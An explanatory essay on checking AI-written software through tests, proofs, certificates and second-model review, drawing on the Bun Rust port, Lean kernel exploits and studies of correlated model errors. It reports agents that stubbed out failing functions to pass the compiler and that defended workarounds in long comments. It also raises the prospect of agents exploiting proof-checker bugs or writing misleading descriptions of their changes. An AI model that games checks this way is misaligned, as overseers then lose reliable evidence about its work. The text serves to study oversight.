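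Giving a model better information helps only to a limited extent. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models an explicit specification and inputs already known to trigger the faults, but the tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. Even with the right input, a model can presumably still expect the wrong output. Models can also write tests that reject correct code. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found 151 errors in test suites from three older tools, including GPT-4o, and many of the tests expected something that the code was never meant to do. An agent that relies on such a test may change correct code to make the test pass.

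A supervisor can therefore let agents write the code that runs the tests, but the expected answers should come from a source other than the agents. If the agents must write them too, they should do so before they write the program.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest public example of testing code instead of reading it is the rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs that has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in the language Zig, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he supervised alone while up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and that the port took 11 days. He thinks three engineers would have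 needed a year to do it by hand.

The change added more than a million lines. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but for most of it he relied on other checks:

- The Rust compiler at one point reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through.
- Bun's existing test suite contained 60,624 tests on Linux, which made about 1.39 million separate comparisons between actual and expected results.
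- Other copies of Claude reviewed each change.

The test suite was the strongest of these. The Bun team had built it for the Zig version, and because its tests are in TypeScript, they run on either version. The expected answers were written before the new code, so they can't be based on its mistakes. Sumner also kept Bun's architecture, so he only had to test the fairly narrow claim that the new program does what the old one did. The suite could not show that the old design was good. The agents' payment service has no predecessor, and no one has 60,000 tests for it.

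Even here, the agents found ways to pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, empty stand-ins that the compiler accepts because they are valid Rust. The agents also began to write long comments defending their workarounds, so in this case a fuller explanation was a sign of worse code. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

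A test sometimes fails because it is out of date. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of memory for nested calls. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file, so the test failed, and someone had to decide whether to change the program or the test.

That sort of decision is easy to abuse. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade-press report from May, mentions critics who objected that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a test can stay in place with a different expected result. A supervisor can deal with this by asking for a list of every edited test with a reason for each, which would be far shorter than a million lines.

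### What Bun's tests missed

On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the port after confirming that the tests were really running. By 8 July he knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug in the Rust version of Bun involved a line that added a file to the list Bun reloads when a programmer edits it, and also checked that the file had gone to the right place. Zig runs such a line in every build, but the Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes entirely from the release build that users get. That build therefore never added the file. The debug build, which developers use for testing, worked, so tests have to run on the same build that users will have.

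Another bug involved text in UTF-16, which encodes characters in pairs of bytes. If a file had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one and the Rust version crashed. A property-based test with files of random length would have caught this almost at once, since half of all lengths are odd.

In a third case, Claude set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment accurately calling the number a "stand-in" until a later phase. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A search for words like "stand-in" would have found the comment, and a test with 300,000 long filenames would have shown that the change mattered. The smaller limit also exposed an old mistake, where the code counted one place too far in a list. Claude had copied this mistake faithfully from the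 Zig version, so comparing the two versions could not have revealed it until the limit changed.

So 1.39 million comparisons passed while at least 19 faults remained. Nineteen is also only the number that somebody had noticed in eight weeks.

After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. A fuzzer generates inputs automatically and watches for crashes. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. Even with that many runs, fuzzing is a weak check of correctness, because a parser can return the wrong result without crashing.

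The compiler's protection is also incomplete, because about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the memory rules. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, sees the number of these blocks as a sign that the port failed to deliver the promised safety. Sumner replies that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a call to a C library, and that he expects the number of blocks to fall. Reviewers can at least use the marks to find where to look, which they could not do in Zig.

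But a fault in an unsafe block can cause failures far outside it. In *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (2026), Bae reports that a Microsoft lab found such faults in Rust's standard library, and that programs written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. A checker called Miri can detect some of these faults by running the code step by step. *2026 W20* (2026), a summary of changes to Bun from around the time of the merge, records that the team began running Miri on parts of the port and, in the same piece of work, fixed a serious memory fault.

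### Checks by people outside the project

Most of these figures come from Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model, but outsiders have tested a few of his claims. He wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been running on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched the program file on his own computer for Bun's version number and found 1.4.0, when the newest public release was 1.3.14. He would have found the older number if Claude Code had still been using the public release. This check still relies on Anthropic in a sense, because the company put the version number in the file, though not to persuade him.

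Prisma, a company that hosts its customers' programs on Bun, had stronger evidence. It pauses idle programs to save resources and resumes them when a request arrives. After a pause, the old Bun still treated dead database connections as live, so new queries hung forever without an error. A second fault, a memory leak, was tested by running the same script on both versions, which is a small differential test. Sumner quotes Prisma's Alexey Orlenko as finding that the Rust version handled these failures "perfectly". Prisma chose the tests because the faults had hurt its own service, so the tests are more independent than any the Bun team could have picked.

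Bun is also meant to replace an older program, Node.js, whose developers have their own test suite. According to Bun (2026), version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of those tests than version 1.3. It passes 403 of 415 tests for one web module but only 22 of 110 for the debugging module. Nobody at Bun chose the expected answers, and users can see from the breakdown which parts to avoid. However, agents that can read the tests may write code to suit them, so Bun could do somewhat better on the tests than on other inputs.

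The suite passed after 11 days, but the first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Sumner had written that in May he was confident enough to commit to the port but not to release it. This fits the advice in *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* to demand stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to undo. Users were less patient than Sumner. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 2,475 open pull requests from the project's bot on 27 July, up from 1,277 on 9 July, and by August Piirainen put the project's total at more than 5,000.

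The delay doesn't measure how much the tests had missed, because open pull requests aren't faults and the release contained many new features as well as the port. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 more fixed issues on 10 October, but that count can include faults older than the port. The queue of pull requests does show that agents were proposing changes faster than the project could decide on them, even with one of the largest test suites of any such project.

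## What do proofs and checkable certificates settle?

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas even 100 billion fuzzing runs on Bun's parsers left some untried. The agents that built a system can write the proof themselves. If someone else can check it with a simple program they trust, it doesn't matter whether the agents are honest or careful.

### An answer that comes with its own evidence

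Suppose a shop has five services and two servers. Some services interfere with each other, and any two that do must run on different servers. A program reads the list of interfering pairs and reports whether any arrangement works. In mathematical terms, it determines whether a graph is two-colourable, where the points are services and the lines join pairs that interfere. If the program answers only yes or no, the shop has to trust the answer.

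McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe programs that hand over a certificate with each answer:

- **If the answer is yes**, the certificate is the arrangement. A checker goes through the list and confirms that each pair is on different servers.
- **If the answer is no**, the certificate is a ring of interfering pairs with an odd number of services in it. Suppose A interferes with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A is on server 1, B must be on 2, C on 1, D on 2 and E on 1. But E and A interfere, so no arrangement works. The checker confirms that each pair is on the list, that the ring closes and that its length is odd.

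The program can find either certificate with one search:

1. Put one service on server 1, everything that interferes with it on server 2, and so on, noting which service decided each placement. Start again with any service this doesn't reach.
2. Go through the list of pairs. If every pair is split, hand over the arrangement.
3. If two interfering services are on the same server, follow the notes back from both until the trails meet. The trails and the pair form an odd ring.

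The user only has to see why an odd ring rules out an arrangement. She doesn't have to understand this search or know that every impossible case contains an odd ring. A faulty or deceptive program can't produce a valid certificate for a wrong answer, because none exists. The odd ring also shows that a short piece of evidence is sometimes enough to verify that something can't be done, which was so hard to check for the maze.

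A certificate can be much stronger evidence than a convincing explanation. Suppose 99% of right answers come with a valid certificate, and a slightly faulty checker accepts one wrong answer in 10,000. An accepted certificate then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900, and would raise the supervisor's confidence in the answer from 90% to about 99.999%.

Mehlhorn and Näher came to favour certificates after an error in their own software. A program added to their library in 1991 decided whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later, a researcher sent them a drawing, with no crossings, of a graph that the program had said could not be drawn that way. The program implemented a correct algorithm incorrectly, and users had accepted its answers partly because of the algorithm's reputation. Later versions gave evidence for negative answers as well as positive ones.

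McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but a payment service keeps running instead of computing one answer and stopping. The shop could still compare its orders with the card company's statement every night and list any order charged twice. This check would catch a double charge only after the customer had paid.

### Programs that come with a proof

To prevent the charge, the evidence has to cover everything the program might do. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes how a computer can safely run code from a source it has no reason to trust. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had applied the method to code that runs inside an operating system. It has four steps:

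1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The sender compiles the program and writes a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver works out from the delivered code what the proof has to establish, and a simple checker tests the proof against that.
4. If the proof passes, the receiver can run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

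A digital signature would show only who sent the code, and even trusted people make mistakes. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails. If it still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. The proof applies to the binary that runs, which is where Thompson's back door was, rather than to the source code. But a policy that covers only memory might not rule out an extra password.

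Necula's main example is a program that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the program reads only valid memory and returns a whole number, but not that the number is the sum. A program that returned 7 for every list could pass the same check.

Proof assistants can handle much richer statements. In Lean, one such assistant, people or models write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. The tools used to find a proof don't have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow.

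This lets people rely on proofs that nobody could read. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions that Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who trusts the kernel has to read only that one-line statement and the definitions it depends on.

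An agent writing a proof in Lean can put `sorry` in place of a part it hasn't proved, and the editor can still show a theorem as proved if the gap is in something the theorem depends on. A supervisor can find the gap with a command that lists the theorem's axioms. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and for high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. The supervisor writes the theorem in her own file, and comparator checks whether the agent's proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel. She still has to make sure that the statement means what she intends.

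### A valid proof about the wrong thing

Suppose the agents add one rule to the original payment service: the database refuses to store a key it already holds. They then prove that no key is ever stored twice. For every key k, at every moment:

stored(k) ≤ 1

The database starts empty, so the statement is true at first. Only step 4 stores a key, and the database rejects a second copy, so no step can make the statement false. A crash can't make it false either, because a crash stores nothing. The statement therefore stays true however long the service runs.

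The proof is valid, but a customer can still pay twice. A crash just after the charge leads to two charges but only one stored key, because only the retry stores it. The theorem is about the shop's database, when the supervisor needed one about the card company's log:

charges(k) ≤ 1

The agents can't prove this for the original design, because the crash is a counterexample. Trying to prove it might have led them to the fault.

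Even this statement is too weak, because a service that never charges anyone satisfies it. A version that stores the key before charging, with the database refusing duplicates, also satisfies it. If that version crashes between the two steps, the customer could get the goods for free. The supervisor should also require charges(k) = 1 before the shop sends the goods. Neither statement specifies the amount, so a service that charged £1 for every order would satisfy both.

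The agents can prove the stronger specification for the repaired design, but only if they assume that the card company never charges twice for the same key. If the company deletes keys too soon, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to this shop. The agents could even prove charges(k) ≤ 1 for the original design if they left crashes and simultaneous requests out of their mathematical model of the service.

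So the 99.999% figure would apply only to the stated theorem. If there is a 5% chance that the specification misses something the owner wants, even a flawless proof leaves up to a 5% chance that the design is wrong.

### How well models write verified programs

Models have become good at meeting formal specifications they are given. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 82% in Dafny (a language designed for verification). On the narrower task of pure verification in Dafny, the best results rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

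*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests proofs about Rust systems. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 tasks, averaging $13.70 and 15 minutes each. It completed 87% of 460 tasks that came without helper lemmas (intermediate results that make a proof easier), but those cost $52 each. Newer models probably do better.

Results are weaker when models also have to write the formal specifications. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models produced 2,727 functions in C, of which 31.4% passed the verifier. Among functions with loops or concurrency (running several tasks at once), about 12% passed. The models did better when the prompt gave them a more complete specification. The models included Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, so their age may explain part of the weaker results.

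A failed proof is visible, but a weak specification may not be, because a verifier accepts it as readily as a strong one. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that verification tools establish that a program meets its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people wanted. The success rates above therefore don't show how often a specification is too weak or trivially true.

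A supervisor can adapt mutation testing to look for weak specifications. For example, if an engineer deletes the step that charges the card, the proof that no key is stored twice will still pass, which shows that the theorem doesn't cover charging.

### Bugs in and around proved software

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left its input unchanged at both steps would satisfy this theorem too, but the agents also proved facts about the compression format, and Lean (2026) reports that the program passed the test suite.

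kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems, so that the attacker wouldn't know the code was verified, and set a Claude agent to work. About 106 million fuzzing runs found no memory faults in the verified code, but the agent found two bugs outside it:

- The part that reads archive files had no theorems. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made it run out of memory.
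- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, reserved n + 24 bytes to store n bytes of data. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23, and the program could write past the end of that space.

The post compares this with earlier tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Those tests found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. In both cases, the proofs held for the parts they covered.

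The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it. According to the developers' post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug in that checker. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. They warn in their release note (Lean, 2026) that the kernel bug worked even against comparator.

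More fixes followed in August, some for faults that OpenAI's internal models had found (Lean, 2026). Both the kernel and nanoda had accepted one bogus proof. Another exploit needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. In September, Trail of Bits produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by exploiting a disagreement between Lean's logic and its compiled code. In that case the kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

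Most of these exploits needed carefully crafted input, so an honest mistake is unlikely to get past a checker the same way. But the agents that ported Bun used stubs to satisfy the compiler, and a more capable agent might look for a bug in a proof checker. A false proof that the payment service charges once would probably escape the scrutiny that a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts, because it confirms what everyone hoped. Running a second, independent kernel helps, since a false proof then has to pass both.

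### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results, some checked in Lean and some not. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal version by late November.

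A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them, along with a construction that the other two borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other coverage credits outside experts. The withdrawals confirm that the warning was justified, but they don't show how reliable the formal results are, because it isn't clear whether any of the three manuscripts had a Lean proof.

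Mathematicians have to read the arguments for the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the unformalized proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

Checking a formal proof also doesn't verify what its author says about it, such as claims about the history of the problem. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. The company claimed that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

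### An old dispute about proofs of programs

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before models could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, discussing it, simplifying it and using the result. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to a verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED".

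Defenders of verification can answer that a machine-checked proof doesn't need readers, because the kernel checks every step however long the proof is. Lean's recent history supports this answer, though people are still involved. Nobody has to read 13 million lines about Fermat, but many people and models have examined and attacked the kernel, and the developers have fixed what they found. The scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues wanted for every proof can go instead to the one small program that checks them all.

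Another of their objections is harder to answer. They argued that proving a program meets its specification has value only if the two originate independently. In practice, when a program fails, people change one to suit the other. The agents that misread the £50 rule could write their misreading into the specification, the code and the proof, and the kernel would accept all three.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish what an algorithm does on an abstract machine, which follows its rules by definition, but can't guarantee how a program will behave on a physical machine, because running it is a causal process. Several verification researchers protested that he was attacking a claim they didn't make. On the usual view, a proof shows that the program meets its specification if the compiler and hardware behave as the model assumes.

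Fetzer was right that the condition can fail. McConnell and colleagues mention a Pentium chip that divided some numbers wrongly because a lookup table was incomplete. They also mention Verisoft, a project to verify a whole stack of hardware and software, which would leave fewer assumptions. Some assumptions always remain, including the soundness of the logic, which a consistent system of this kind can't prove, by Gödel's theorem. But other ways of checking software also depend on hardware, so the remaining assumptions are a reason to test as well as prove. For example, stopping a test copy of the payment service after a charge can reveal a crash that the agents left out of their model.

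### Who can judge a specification?

The shop owner knows that delivery is free only above £50 after discounts, but she probably can't read Lean, and an engineer who can may not know the rule. They need to check together that the formal version matches what the owner wants.

A short specification makes this easier. Nobody could review 13 million lines of proof, but many people can understand the statement of Fermat's theorem. Similarly, "No customer pays twice for one order" is much easier to judge than the code that prevents it. However, a short statement can depend on long definitions. The engineer has to check how the agents defined a charge, and whether their model of the service can crash, before relying on charges(k) ≤ 1.

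Even a very short specification can miss what people want. Leftpad is a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. In the Lean version that Wayne presents, one theorem is about the length of the result and another is that the original text comes at the end. In *Breaking provably correct Leftpad*, Plant tried ordinary inputs on several "provably correct" versions, and they didn't all give the results he expected. Length is easy to get wrong because a computer can store "é" as two units, an "e" and an accent, so a program that counts units may add one space too few.

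Other specifications have to be long. De Millo and colleagues observed that specifications for a real compiler or operating system fill volumes, and that nobody believes they are complete. A shop's rules for discounts, refunds and tax may be nearly as long as the code that applies them, and reading them in Lean may be no easier than reading the code. A supervisor might reasonably ask for proofs of a few short statements about money and rely on tests for the rest.

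An engineer can turn even a formal specification into examples for the owner to check, such as the £60 basket with the £15 voucher. The owner can then reject a specification based on a misreading before the agents spend time proving that their code meets it.

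## Can a second model do the checking?

A second model can read specifications, tests and explanations in minutes, while people need longer to check them. In the Bun port, copies of Claude reviewed code that other copies had written. Such a review is less useful if the reviewer misses the same flaws as the builder.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flawed designs. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they always miss the same designs, both miss 20%, and the second review adds nothing. Most cases fall in between, and the correlation ρ (rho) measures where, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. If each reviewer misses a share p:

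P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both models miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%.

The table also shows how confident a supervisor could be after two approvals, if she started out 90% confident that a design was sound and each reviewer approves 99% of sound designs. One approval would raise her confidence to 97.8%.

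| Correlation | Flawed designs that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Confidence after two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 97.8% |

So she needs to know the correlation as well as how good each reviewer is.

### Programs written separately that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

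Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

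Each version was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected from independent versions, based on the published statistics. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Knight and Leveson had already cleaned up the specification after an earlier experiment, so they blamed difficult parts of the problem rather than unclear wording. Shared teaching doesn't explain the common faults either, since in a preliminary analysis all of them involved versions from both universities. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply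 to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says they misdescribed it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents, using the same specification, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if versions failed independently.

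Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The program has to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these agents' versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them. Writing the program in a different language didn't prevent this. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

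Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single versions to 131 for majority votes of three, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. However, one version failed 10,469 times, more than half of the total for all 48, and a vote easily removes a lone outlier. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty version.

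*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, or 27% when all three came from one model. A vote of five programs achieved only 44%. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

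Changing the prompt made almost no difference to the overlap, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. So telling a copy of the model that built the design to act as a sceptical reviewer may not give it different blind spots. But these experiments measured writing, and a model may notice a mistake in someone else's code that it would have made in its own.

### Different models, same wrong answers

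A supervisor who uses another company's model as a checker may get less independence than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.9% of the time, so a buyer may not be able to tell whether two products are really different.

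Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for which company made them. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures. The first study counted identical wrong answers, while theirs counted failures on the same test. A supervisor can't assume from either result that better models are more independent or less independent.

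*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can lead a vote to the wrong answer. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote was not enough to identify it.

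The correlation also looks high in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for people. But part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical although neither made a mistake. These figures therefore can't go straight into the formula for reviewers.

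Shared errors also distort the grades that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues scored models by comparing their answers with those of a judge model. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. A weak reviewer may therefore approve mistakes it shares with an agent and object to the agent's better ideas. The overrating was often especially large for models from the judge's own company. Researchers often use a different model as judge because models tend to favour their own output, but choosing another model from the same company may not solve the problem.

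### Asking the builder to look again

The simplest option is to have the model review its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without any outside information. Accuracy generally fell, because the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

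Those models are old, and developers have since trained models to check their work as they reason. But a review that improves the average answer can still leave a shared misreading uncorrected. If the agents recheck the £50 rule using only the same sentence, they have no new reason to doubt their reading. By contrast, the agents in the Bun port had outside information because the compiler reported their errors.

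### Can models catch descriptions that don't match the code?

Some descriptions of agents' pull requests are false, and a second model could check each description against the code change. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with real code changes and their commit messages. Claude Sonnet 4 altered some of the messages, for example to name the wrong component or give a false purpose. Six open models then judged whether each message matched its change.

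On average, the models caught 64% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 14% of the matching messages. The paper reports that they caught 86% of mismatches and correctly passed 64% of matching messages, but its breakdown by type of mismatch shows that these two labels are swapped. The models were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to call a matching message "consistent" as a mismatched one (a likelihood ratio of 0.86 ÷ 0.36). The ratio was 5.5 for Kimi K2, the best model by this measure, and only 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, which passed most of the mismatched messages.

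False purposes were among the hardest errors to catch. The models detected 47% of them on average, compared with 69% of wrong components. In one case, a change deleted a debugging line to fix a bug. The altered message described the deletion correctly but said it was for "improved monitoring". One of the stronger models accepted the message under all four prompting methods, since nothing in the change contradicted the stated purpose.

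All six models missed the same 1,272 of the 19,967 mismatches. If their misses had been independent, multiplying their miss rates would predict about 19 shared misses. A spot check by Zhang and colleagues suggests that about 330 of the mismatches may be mislabeled, far too few to explain the gap. Approval from all six models is therefore much less reliable than the multiplication suggests.

A reviewer can also fail by objecting to almost everything. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare 1,991 functions from popular projects with their documentation. With ordinary prompts, the models flagged 82% to 97% of the functions, often because the documentation left out details of the code. Documentation is supposed to leave out details, so most of these flags were useless.

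Xu and colleagues got better results by having the model fill in a form:

1. Summarise the documentation, then the code.
2. List anything the documentation promises that the code doesn't do.
3. List anything in the code that contradicts the documentation.
4. List anything in the code that the documentation doesn't mention.

A separate program then discards the fourth list. This cut the share of functions flagged to 17%. People checked the flagged functions and found a real mismatch in 63% of them. That was 211 functions, or 11% of the total. The researchers used only 52 functions to measure how many mismatches the tool missed, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

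About a third of the false alarms arose because the model couldn't see a function that the code called. Likewise, a reviewer that sees only one file of the payment service could report that nothing prevents double charges, even though the card company prevents them.

The two studies also got their mismatches from different sources. Xu and colleagues tested an older detector on artificially paired code and comments, and 83% of its flags were right. On real code, it flagged every function, and only 8% of the flags in a sample were right. The rates for Zhang's altered messages may therefore not hold for false descriptions that agents write themselves.

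### Debate and critique

A supervisor can have a reviewer attack the design while the builder defends it, instead of asking the reviewer for a verdict. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Each model is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the weakest step in the other's argument.

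In the payment service, a debate might go like this:

1. The builder claims that the service charges each payment once.
2. The critic replies that a crash can lead to a second charge.
3. The builder answers that the stored key would prevent it.
4. The critic points out that the service stores the key only after charging.

The judge can settle the dispute by reading steps 3 and 4 of the code. Debate improves on an ordinary explanation here because she doesn't have to think of the crash herself or read the rest of the service. But if both debaters had misread the £50 rule, they would have nothing to dispute.

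*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to look for faults in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Another approach is to train the builder to write work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on school mathematics problems against a much weaker checker. In some rounds the strong model had to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and in others wrong solutions that would fool it. The checker learned from both. The correct solutions also became easier for people in a hurry to judge, whereas training for correct answers alone had made solutions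 harder to follow.

That training needed problems with known answers, and a new design doesn't come with one. In 2025, DeepSeek applied a related idea to written proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2. One model graded the proofs, and a further check tested whether the faults it reported were real, which discouraged it from inventing faults.

Debate has its own problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that must contain a mistake, although neither side knows where. Suppose the builder divides every possible sequence of crashes and retries into 300 cases and argues that each is safe. The critic is sure the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty case. If only one case is faulty and the judge picks one at random, she has a 1 in 300 chance of finding it. She also can't reject every long argument that the critic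 calls flawed without locating the flaw, because some long arguments are sound.

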